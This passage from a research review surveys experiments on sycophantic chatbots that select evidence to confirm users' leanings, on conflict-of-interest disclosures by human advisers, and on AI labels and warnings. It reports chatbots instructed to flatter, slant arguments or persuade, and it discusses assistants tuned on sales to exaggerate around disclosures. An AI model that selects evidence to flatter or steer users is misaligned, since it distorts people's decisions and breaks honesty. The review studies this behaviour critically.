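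| However it liked (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People using the ordinary chatbot, which had no instruction to agree with anyone, found the rule no more often than people using the one built to confirm guesses. People who saw random sequences found it five times as often. The fifth version had instructions to flatter participants but none about how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. That result is hard to explain if flattering language was the main problem, and it fits better with the choice of examples mattering most.

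Participants also found the rule twice as often with random sequences as with sequences chosen to contradict them. An assistant that always disagrees with the user is still selecting its evidence. Random sequences worked best, but about 70% of the people who saw them still failed to find the rule. The sequences mostly made people doubt their first guess, which was an improvement because that guess was usually wrong.

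Dropout was highest in the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if everyone who left had failed to find the rule, the gap in discovery would still be large. A more serious limitation is that the experiment took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer. Batista and Griffiths accept that political or social beliefs may be harder to shift, or easier, since developers train chatbots carefully to avoid giving offence on those subjects.

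### Advice that slants and still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more encouraging result. They had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a bank account and a fund, or deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes beforehand. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, with instructions that imitated the style of ordinary consumer products.

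To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann had another AI model check which of 201 listed arguments the chatbot raised in each conversation, and they compared a sample of that model's ratings with human assistants' ratings. On average, 62% of the arguments the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, so it was selecting evidence to suit the participant. They later sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including ones released in 2026, and every model favoured the user's side on average.

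Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.216 standard deviations, with each side accounting for about half of the change. In the seven tasks that had a correct answer, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller if they had talked to the chatbot. However, 82% of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people further apart.

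In a third group, the chatbot was also instructed to help participants feel confident about their leaning. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the benefit mostly disappeared. The gap between the two sides was about the same as among people who had talked to no chatbot. Accuracy improved less, and the improvement was no longer clearly different from zero once the analysis allowed for differences between people and tasks. But in the tasks with no correct answer, these participants became surer than anyone else that they had made the best decision for themselves. More selection therefore harmed people's judgement compared with less selection.

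### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did better with a sycophantic chatbot than with no advice, while Batista and Griffiths found that people did much worse with a sycophantic chatbot than with an unbiased source. The same assistant can produce both results. Neither experiment included the other's comparison, so we don't know how much more an impartial chatbot would have helped with the tax bill, or whether people would have solved the number puzzle more often on their own than with ordinary GPT-5.1.

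The chatbots also differed in what they left out. In the decision tasks, the chatbot slanted the evidence but still supplied a good deal that people hadn't thought of. Nearly four in ten of the arguments went against the participant's leaning, and the chatbot sometimes gave a number close to the right answer. In the number puzzle, a sequence that fitted the guess was useless for finding the real rule, so a chatbot that offered only such sequences left out all the useful evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern within their own data. Opinions converged more in conversations where the chatbot raised a greater share of opposing arguments or stated more facts, although these are correlations and the participants partly steered the conversations.

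Both experiments were much shorter than the conversations that prompted Chandra and colleagues' model. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined records from people who had gone through such episodes and found that the chatbots were highly sycophantic and that people spent extreme amounts of time talking to them. Many of these users came to believe that the chatbot was conscious or that they had invented fantastic technologies with it. Three minutes on a tax question can't show the effect of months of such conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no trend across their ten tasks, but each task was on a new subject, so a mistaken belief had no chance to build up.

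Participants in both experiments received no warning about sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that many already knew about it from using chatbots in everyday life. On their account, the AI's advice combines useful information with a push in the direction the user already favours, and a user who knows the usual size of the push can subtract it and keep the information. Consistent with this, the gap between opposite sides shrank by about 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by about 0.10 among the rest. But participants were not randomly assigned to use AI often, so frequent users may differ from the rest in many other ways.

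This kind of discounting corrects only for the bias the user expects. If a chatbot is more sycophantic than the ones she is used to, she discounts too little and mistakes the remaining bias for evidence. This would explain why the more sycophantic chatbot cancelled the benefit, since participants didn't know its instructions had changed.

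## How human advisers and their clients react to disclosed conflicts of interest

Human advisers have a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from advice that isn't best for the client. If they have to disclose this, they know the client is wary, and they may make their advice more or less biased than the client expects. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported an experiment in which disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more and left clients worse off. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

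### The coin-jar experiment

The experiment involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who each played either an adviser or a client for six rounds. In each round, clients guessed the value of a jar of coins. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06, with an average of $18.16. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each client. Nobody knew who had advised whom. Clients then saw the jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, before guessing.

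Clients earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisers earned money on the same scale as their client. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned money only if the client guessed at least 50 cents too high, and they earned more for larger overestimates, up to $5.50. For about half of these advisers, the client saw a note in large bold type below the suggestion, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. Only one round, drawn at random, counted for payment.

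All advisers also recorded a private estimate, which earned them up to $2 if it was accurate. The difference between the private estimate and their suggestion shows how much they exaggerated.

| Average per round | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
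| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Client's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration. Clients discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses rose. The increases in exaggeration and in clients' errors were statistically significant, but the extra discounting and the higher guesses were not. The changes in both sides' earnings fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

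The results are also harder to interpret because people tend to undervalue jars of coins, so exaggerated advice can bring a client's guess closer to the true value. This is probably why an undisclosed conflict cost clients almost nothing. With disclosure, their average guess was almost exactly right, but they lost money because individual guesses missed by more in both directions. Cain therefore recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what advisers without a conflict privately estimated. On that measure, clients earned $2.42 with no conflict, $1.89 with an undisclosed conflict and $1.42 with a disclosed one. The drop from $1.89 to $1.42 is statistically significant.

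In the last three rounds, everyone learned the jar's true value after guessing. This kind of feedback had eliminated most of the receivers' error in the secret-number game, but here clients earned slightly less with feedback than without it. Three rounds may have been too few.

### A second test with house prices

A later experiment avoided the problem of undervalued coins. Cain reports it in the dissertation, and it became the main study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. The 261 participants guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,400 on average. Clients saw a photograph, a map and a description of each house, and advisers also saw its tax valuation and the prices of comparable houses nearby. Each client kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied out the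 disclosure by hand.

| Average per house | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Suggestion minus private estimate | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Amount the client took off the suggestion | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Client's guess | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Client's earnings | $1.37 | $0.87 |
| Adviser's earnings | $2.67 | $2.98 |

Clients whose adviser had no conflict earned $1.86. This time, disclosure made clients discount the advice significantly more, and discounting moved them towards the true price. Clients told of the conflict still earned over a third less than clients who knew nothing about it, a statistically significant difference. Clients' guesses and advisers' earnings rose slightly with disclosure, but neither rise was statistically significant.

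In these experiments, clients discounted the advice too little, and advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed. The clients' error alone would have made disclosure a weak protection but not a harmful one. The harm came from the advisers' added exaggeration. If advisers had kept to $236,138 and clients had still taken off $25,609, the average guess would have been about $210,500, closer to the true price than the $221,209 that clients guessed without a disclosure. Clients may have taken off that much partly because the advice was so extreme, so the real benefit would probably have been smaller.

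### Why clients discount too little

Clients couldn't tell from the disclosure how much a conflict changes an adviser's figure. They also had trouble ignoring a number once they had seen it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it happens even when people know the number is random.

Cain's dissertation describes a test of whether warnings prevent anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million. Students first said whether the answer was above or below a suggested figure, which was 50% too high or 50% too low. One group read that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, and another that it came from someone who wanted a low one. A third group read that its author "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another", and a fourth read that the figure was random. Accurate answers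 improved a student's chance of winning $100.

The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. A warning that named the direction of the bias worked no better than a vague one. But only about 28 students saw each warning, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Some of the warnings must also have been confusing. The researchers paired each one with both high and low figures, so a student could read that someone wanted a high answer next to a figure far below the truth.

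A second opinion can help, but only under narrow conditions. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) summarise a further study from Cain and colleagues' 2011 paper. People who heard from a single conflicted adviser took the advice more or less at face value, with or without disclosure. Those who also heard from an adviser with no conflict gave the conflicted advice less weight, but only if they got both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased.

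### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their figures to offset the discount they expect clients to apply. In moral licensing, advisers feel freer to mislead clients who have been warned.

Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that strategic exaggeration is puzzling at first. Advisers who cared only about money and could gain by exaggerating more should have done so before any disclosure. The explanation makes more sense if something was already holding them back, such as conscience or the fear of being too obvious. In one of the 2011 follow-up studies, many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected clients to reject an obvious exaggeration.

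The evidence for moral licensing was clearer, although it came from people's judgements of biased advice. They considered misleading a client less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict. *Essays on Promises, Trust and Disclosure* (Ismayilov, 2015) gives the ratings as 5.4 on a seven-point scale without disclosure and 3.6 with it.

Ismayilov and Jan Potters then tested whether licensing changes what advisers do. In their experiment with 170 students at Tilburg University, advisers knew what two options would pay each side and recommended one as better for the client. When the temptation was large, one option paid the adviser three times as much as the client, and the other did the reverse. With disclosure, clients saw the adviser's payoffs but not their own. Advisers also estimated how likely clients were to follow each recommendation, so the researchers could check whether advisers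 lied more because they expected clients to react differently or because they felt less guilty.

Disclosure raised the rate of deceptive advice by 9% when the temptation was small and by 2% when it was large, and neither change was statistically significant. Advisers didn't expect clients to react strongly to the disclosure, and the researchers found no support for licensing. In another version, clients could choose whether to have the adviser's payoffs revealed. Clients asked for this in 55 of 72 cases, and their requests didn't lead advisers to lie more, though advisers might have seen a request as a sign of distrust.

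The study did not find the effect, but it doesn't rule it out either. The main comparison involved only 49 pairs, and the researchers had planned the study around an increase in deception of about half, so they could have missed a smaller one. Their advisers could also only lie or tell the truth, so they had no way to exaggerate more, whereas an adviser who had already overstated the value of a coin jar by $3 could add another $4.

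Some readers drew much firmer conclusions. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, described disclosure policies as "very likely exacerbating the problem of bias in medicine". Experiments in which students estimate the value of coins and houses cannot establish that disclosure policies worsen bias in medicine.

### When distrusted advice is harder to refuse

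After a disclosure, clients may follow advice even when they know it is bad. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, showed this with members of the public, who chose between two lotteries in front of an adviser they had just met. Die-roll A offered better prizes than die-roll B, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. Most advisers had a conflict of interest because they got a prize of their own only if the client chose B. Some of these advisers had to write "it is in my interest that you choose die B" on the form they handed to the client.

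The form also listed the prizes for both lotteries, so clients could see that A was better. The table shows how many clients in five experiments chose B after an adviser with a conflict recommended it.

| Experiment | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed | Third party disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 53% | 81% | Not tested |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | Not tested |
| Disclosure by a third party | Not tested | 84% | 52% |
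| Third party, without the adviser's knowledge | Not tested | 92% | 47% |
| Client chose after the adviser had left | 15% | 59% | Not tested |

In the first experiment, clients trusted the advice less after a disclosure and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and were more uncomfortable about refusing. Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pressure, neither of which has much to do with discounting the advice. A disclosure can sound like a request for a favour ("I only get a prize if you choose B"), and it can make refusal look like an accusation of dishonesty.

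The results for third-party disclosure support this explanation. Clients had similarly low trust in the advice whether the adviser or a third party disclosed the conflict, but they were much more likely to choose B when the adviser told them personally. In a version of the fourth experiment where the adviser knew about the third party's note, 72% chose B. In another part of the fifth experiment, 88% of clients chose B in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict, but the figure fell to 50% when they could reconsider in private.

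These experiments offer only weak evidence that disclosure makes advisers behave worse. In the first, 88% of advisers recommended B after disclosing and 77% without disclosing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One result does suggest licensing. When the client chose B, the adviser could take either lottery, and 62% of advisers who had disclosed took A, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. The researchers think that advisers who hadn't disclosed took B to convince themselves that their advice was honest. With larger prizes, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

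### Reputation and competition

The coin-jar advisers had no reputation to lose, because clients couldn't identify them or choose someone else. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reports an experiment in which clients could rate advisers and choose between them. At Chapman University, 72 people played 29 rounds in groups of two advisers and two clients. Clients chose between two jars of coins that only the advisers could see. In most rounds, they first chose an adviser using star ratings from earlier clients, then saw that adviser's estimates for both jars. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who picked them and another 50 cents if the client then chose jar A. In half the sessions, clients knew about this bonus.

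After choosing a jar, clients learned its value and got an estimate of the other jar's value, accurate to within $2. They then rated the adviser from one to five stars. An extra star raised an adviser's chance of being picked over a rival by about 32 percentage points, so advisers had reason to protect their ratings.

Most jars appeared twice, so Deck and Tracy could compare an adviser's estimates of the same jar with and without the bonus. When clients didn't know about the bonus, reputation and competition kept advice honest, and the bonus made no significant difference to the estimates. When clients did know, the bias returned, and advisers valued a jar 52 cents higher if it carried the bonus.

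This surprising result isn't fully secure. In a simple test, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is 1%, but in the stricter analysis, which allows for each adviser having made many estimates, it is about 10%. The bias was also small, at about 3% of the value of an average jar, whereas disclosure had added almost $4 of exaggeration in the original experiment. However, the bonus was smaller than the fee for being picked, and Deck and Tracy caution that reputation might not restrain advisers who have more to gain.

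Clients may have harmed themselves more than the advisers harmed them. Clients who received the disclosure were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose jar A than clients who saw the same estimates without it. Deck and Tracy suggest that these clients underestimated the conflict or wanted to help the adviser, which would fit the die-roll experiments.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. Deck and Tracy cite a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But prescriptions for generic versions fell too, so doctors may have become more cautious in general, not just less biased towards companies that paid them. Deck and Tracy also cite a randomised trial in which disclosure made patients more aware of their doctors' links with industry but didn't change their trust or whether they kept their appointments.

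### Did the successful experiments make lying too obvious?

Other experiments found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that three of them made it unrealistically clear that advisers were lying.

In an experiment by Koch and Schmidt, disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build reputations. But the advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it. The feedback showed clients that these advisers had lied, which made the disclosed conflict look much worse. Church and Kuang found that disclosure worked when clients could punish bad advice. In their experiment, a client only had to request a penalty, and the system automatically imposed it if the advice was bad. Church and Kuang acknowledge that clients outside the laboratory often can't tell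 whether bad advice came from bias or bad luck.

The third case is Sah's finding that disclosure reduces bias among advisers whose profession puts clients first, as medicine does. In some of these experiments, the medical advisers knew that the option they were recommending was worse, while the financial advisers could be unsure. Cain and Banker say that when Sah removed this difference, the results showed only that disclosure reduces deliberate lying when medical norms apply. They argue that most real doctors face uncertain cases and sincerely come to believe that the profitable treatment is best, rather than choosing between honesty and profit. A patient who learns of the conflict still can't tell whether it affected the advice.

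The argument about when disclosure works is persuasive. Reputations and penalties can restrain an adviser only if someone can recognise bad advice, and disclosure doesn't make that possible. The argument applies especially well to strategic selection, where every statement is true and an adviser can always say that a missing fact seemed unimportant. Deck and Tracy's experiment also supports it, since clients there couldn't prove that an estimate was dishonest and disclosure didn't help.

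Cain and Banker are less convincing when they treat the successful experiments as unrealistic and the failures as a guide to real life. The original coin-jar study, which Cain co-wrote, was artificial in other ways. Its advisers were anonymous students with no professional duties. Those who had disclosed a conflict suggested values that were, on average, about $7 higher than they privately believed, which is hard to explain as unconscious bias. In the die-roll experiments, clients could see that the recommended lottery was worse, so bad advice was at least as obvious as in the studies that Cain and Banker criticise. Some real advice is also easy to check. An investor can compare a fund's fees with those of its rivals, and a regulator can compare thousands of a broker's recommendations.

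### Which reactions could carry over to an AI source

People can discount information too little regardless of who provides it. Random numbers influence people even when they know the numbers are random, so a figure or a list of favourable facts from an AI assistant could also influence them, even if a label above it warns of bias.

To exaggerate strategically, a source only needs to be able to respond to the discount users apply to its advice after a disclosure. A company can do this without understanding its users' psychology, by comparing sales with and without the disclosure and retuning the assistant until sales recover. If it trains the assistant on sales, the adjustment may happen without anyone deciding to make it. The company can also find out when a slant becomes so obvious that users leave, which the more restrained human advisers tried to guess.

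Whether this makes the advice worse depends on what users can check. In Pan and colleagues' model, a judge who gave evidence too little weight got better evidence, because she knew the error rates of the prosecutor's test. Coin-jar clients couldn't check the advisers' figures, so the advisers responded to their scepticism with bigger ones. An assistant that may only select true facts falls between these cases. Once it shows only favourable reviews, it can't make them more favourable, but it can search more reviews for stronger ones.

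Moral licensing can only affect someone who would otherwise feel guilty. These experiments give no reason to think that a language model holds back out of guilt until a notice appears, but the people who write its instructions might. A product manager who would hesitate to hide a commission may feel comfortable with a more slanted assistant if the terms of service mention the commission.

Social pressure is the least likely to carry over to an AI source, because it depends on a person who gains from the advice and will know if the client refuses it. Clients in the die-roll experiments resisted bad advice much better when the disclosure came from a third party and the adviser didn't know about it. A shopper can ignore a chatbot's recommendation without offending anyone, but she could still feel pressure if the chatbot represents someone she wants to help, such as the owner of a small shop.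 Even after the adviser had left, 59% of clients who had received a disclosure followed the bad advice, and those advisers would find out only days later, by whether a voucher arrived.

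## Experiments with identity labels and general bias warnings on AI

A chatbot puts less social pressure on people than a human adviser, so a warning about an AI source might work better than one about a human. Several research teams have tested this by giving people the same chatbot or text under different notices. They usually measured what people thought of the source and how much it changed their views or plans. Notices have often changed opinions of the source without clearly reducing its influence, but two experiments from September 2026 found that a general warning cut political persuasion almost in half.

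### Identity labels

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short message by GPT-4o on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes salaries. They chose questions on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages would persuade and a label could reduce that effect. One group read that the text was "information generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". Another read that a human policy expert had written it, and a third saw no authorship label.

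*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label on a live chatbot. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each exchanged two to six messages with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it, while a control group saw neither. The chatbot couldn't adapt its arguments to the label because it had no information about who had seen it.

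| Comparison | Shift without the AI label (points out of 100) | Difference the AI label made |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues: AI label or no label | 9.4 | +0.1 (−1.7 to +2.0) |
| Gallegos and colleagues: AI label or human label | 10.7 | −1.0 (−2.9 to +0.8) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: AI label or no label | 12.6 | +0.1 (−2.0 to +2.1) |

The brackets give the range of effects that fit the data, at 95% confidence for Gallegos and colleagues and 90% for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. These ranges matter more here than the estimates because a study that finds no significant effect may have shown that the effect is tiny, or may have been too small or too noisy to detect a large one. In both comparisons of a label with no label, even the most favourable end of the range is a reduction of about 2 points, less than a fifth of the shift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had also decided in advance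 to treat anything within 3.7 points as practically no effect, and their result passed that test. This is good evidence that identity labels did very little in these settings.

Inattention doesn't explain the results. Nearly 98% of the people who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label remembered it, and 94.6% of those who saw the AI label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues believed it. That label included the word "expert", which may have made it more flattering than a real one, but the plain label on the British chatbot did no better.

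### When people think the source is human

The effect of an AI label may depend on who people would otherwise think they were talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Participants read that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". Their confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels.

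The researchers also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data, of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. The simpler model left out the label, the chatbot's tone and all their interactions together, so the figure doesn't measure the evidence about the label alone. In the "expert" group, only 45% wrote comments showing that they thought they had talked to a person, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. The study could therefore have underestimated any effect of believing the label, although excluding the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

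Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and did find a difference. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and about 13 among those who believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, a difference of 5.9 points with a range of 2.6 to 9.2. The researchers had expected the AI label to make the chatbot more persuasive, because people might see a machine as neutral and worry less about losing face in front of it. But people rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this seemed to account for much of the gap.

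Ballot and colleagues suggest that health matters more to people personally and that attitudes to AI have grown more cautious since the earlier study. Part of the difference may come from their analysis, because they excluded 87 people who doubted they had talked to a human. Those people were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief, but may have been less trusting in general. If so, removing them from only one group would make the human label look more persuasive than it was.

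An AI label could reduce a chatbot's influence on people who would otherwise take it for a person. It will do less when everyone already knows the assistant is an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 98% to 99% of people in every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing one.

Earlier findings on identity labels look mixed partly because researchers measured different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes one experiment in which people rated a source as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, people judged arguments to be less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. Neither finding shows that a label changes how much people's own views move.

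### A banner that warns about sycophancy

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about how a chatbot behaves. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. Each conversation lasted eight turns, and three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout.

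The first banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second identified the chatbot as an AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third repeated the second and warned of proven "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being". After the chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour.

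The table shows the effect of each banner, compared with no banner, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of −0.18 means that about 57% of the people who saw the banner trusted the chatbot less than the average person who didn't see it. Brackets show 95% ranges.

| Outcome | AI banner | Sycophancy banner | Sycophancy and harm banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
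| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

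The sycophancy banners made people think somewhat less of the chatbot, but they didn't significantly change how people saw the quarrel. This may be partly because people felt no less understood, validated or cared for.

The paper's title is stronger than these results support. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about, and they would conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if the whole range of likely benefits was below that. For people's belief that they were in the right, the ranges for the two sycophancy banners extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The same is true of the shorter sycophancy banner's effect on willingness to repair the quarrel. The plain AI banner and the banner that also mentioned harm did meet this standard for no meaningful benefit on willingness to repair.

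The gap between people's opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them is also less certain than it appears. The longest banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The contrast is clearer for moral trust and willingness to repair. The experiment also can't show how much influence there was for a warning to remove, because everyone in it talked to a sycophantic chatbot.

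Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a notice that a chatbot "may make mistakes" would be just as limited. They cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson about AI didn't reduce people's reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. A warning about mistakes seems even less suited to strategic selection of evidence, which needn't involve mistakes.

### A general warning that reduced persuasion

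The main evidence that general warnings can work comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Some participants read a short paragraph about language models before talking to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. According to the paragraph, models can make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". Operators can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and models "may present information in a biased or selective way". The general version did not mention this particular chatbot's aims.

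In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. A general warning reduced the shift in their answers by 1.8 points out of 100, with a range of 0.7 to 2.9. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, which fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Adding to the warning which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference. Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the general warning reduced the shift by 46%, with a range of 33% to 58%.

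The true percentage may be somewhat higher. The chatbot argued against anyone with a clear opinion, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even without any persuasion. Some of the shift in the unwarned group was probably this drift, which a warning would not prevent. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, because both groups would have drifted.

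The two research teams may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Halving a small shift is a small effect, and Orchinik and Rand could detect it because they asked for people's opinions before and after the chat. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's British sample, 3.7 points corresponded to 0.15 standard deviations. If opinions about housing vary about as much, 1.8 points would be roughly 0.07 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of about that size on people's belief that they were in the right. They measured this belief only after the conversation, so existing differences between people made a small effect harder to detect.

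The chatbots also differed in whose side they took. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot usually argued against users, so a warning gave them a reason to keep the opinion they already held. The sycophantic chatbot told people that they had been right, so heeding a warning meant doubting both the chatbot and themselves. The topic alone doesn't explain the difference in results, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. But nobody has yet tested the same warning on a chatbot that agrees with some users and argues with others.

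In Orchinik and Rand's study, warnings reduced persuasion but did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. This is the reverse of the usual gap. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot people had just used, whereas Orchinik and Rand asked about AI in general, so their participants could have become wary of one political conversation without trusting AI less overall.

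It is harder to say whether the warning protected people. Every chatbot in these two studies was trying to persuade, and without a group that talked to a balanced one, the results can't show whether the warning helped people recognise slanted evidence or made them resist all evidence. Resistance is harmful when the AI is right. Ballot and colleagues' chatbot argued against false beliefs about COVID-19, and the people who knew it was an AI kept more of those beliefs. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people made more accurate decisions after talking to an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot, so a warning that led them to ignore it could have left them worse off. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge the problem and suggest testing whether warnings also weaken persuasion that benefits people.

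### Warnings for people who write with AI

An assistant can also influence someone who never asks it for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers set up to favour one answer. Its suggestions changed both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers reported in a survey afterwards.

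In experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026, *Science Advances*) tested whether warnings stop a biased autocomplete tool from shifting users' attitudes. Some users learned about the bias before they started writing, when they could still reject the suggestions, and others learned about it after they had finished, when they could reconsider what they had written. Neither notice reduced the shift in attitudes.

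*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people writing with an opinionated AI assistant stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluated and elaborated on what the AI offered. A person who does this can reject every suggestion she dislikes and still end up with a one-sided essay, because she never thinks of the arguments she would have come up with on her own. A warning that the suggestions are biased may make her more careful with each one, but it doesn't remind her of those missing arguments.

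### Why people can distrust a source and still follow it

A warning can change rational people's opinion of a source more than it changes their decisions, because trust is only one of the things that determine how much a message influences them. Suppose that a drop of one standard deviation in trust reduces a chatbot's influence by 0.4 standard deviations. A banner that lowers trust by 0.18 standard deviations would then reduce influence by only 0.07, which is probably too little for Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment to have detected. The 0.4 is only an illustration, but trust's limited role may be enough to explain some of the gap between the effects on opinions and decisions.

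People's impressions of a chatbot can also fail to match its influence when no warning is given. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants talked aloud with chatbots that either argued for a position or stayed neutral, with or without sycophancy. Measured opinion change differed between these versions, but participants' ratings of how persuasive the chatbot had been did not reflect those differences. Asking people only whether they felt persuaded would therefore have missed some of the effect.

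Researchers have also proposed more specific causes, including that people don't notice bias when it favours them. Bo et al. (2025) studied novices working with a sycophantic assistant and found that most didn't notice the sycophancy. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, as described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people tended to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. A reader who sees "this chatbot may be biased" could accept the warning in general and still conclude that it doesn't apply to her conversation, because the chatbot seemed fair to her.

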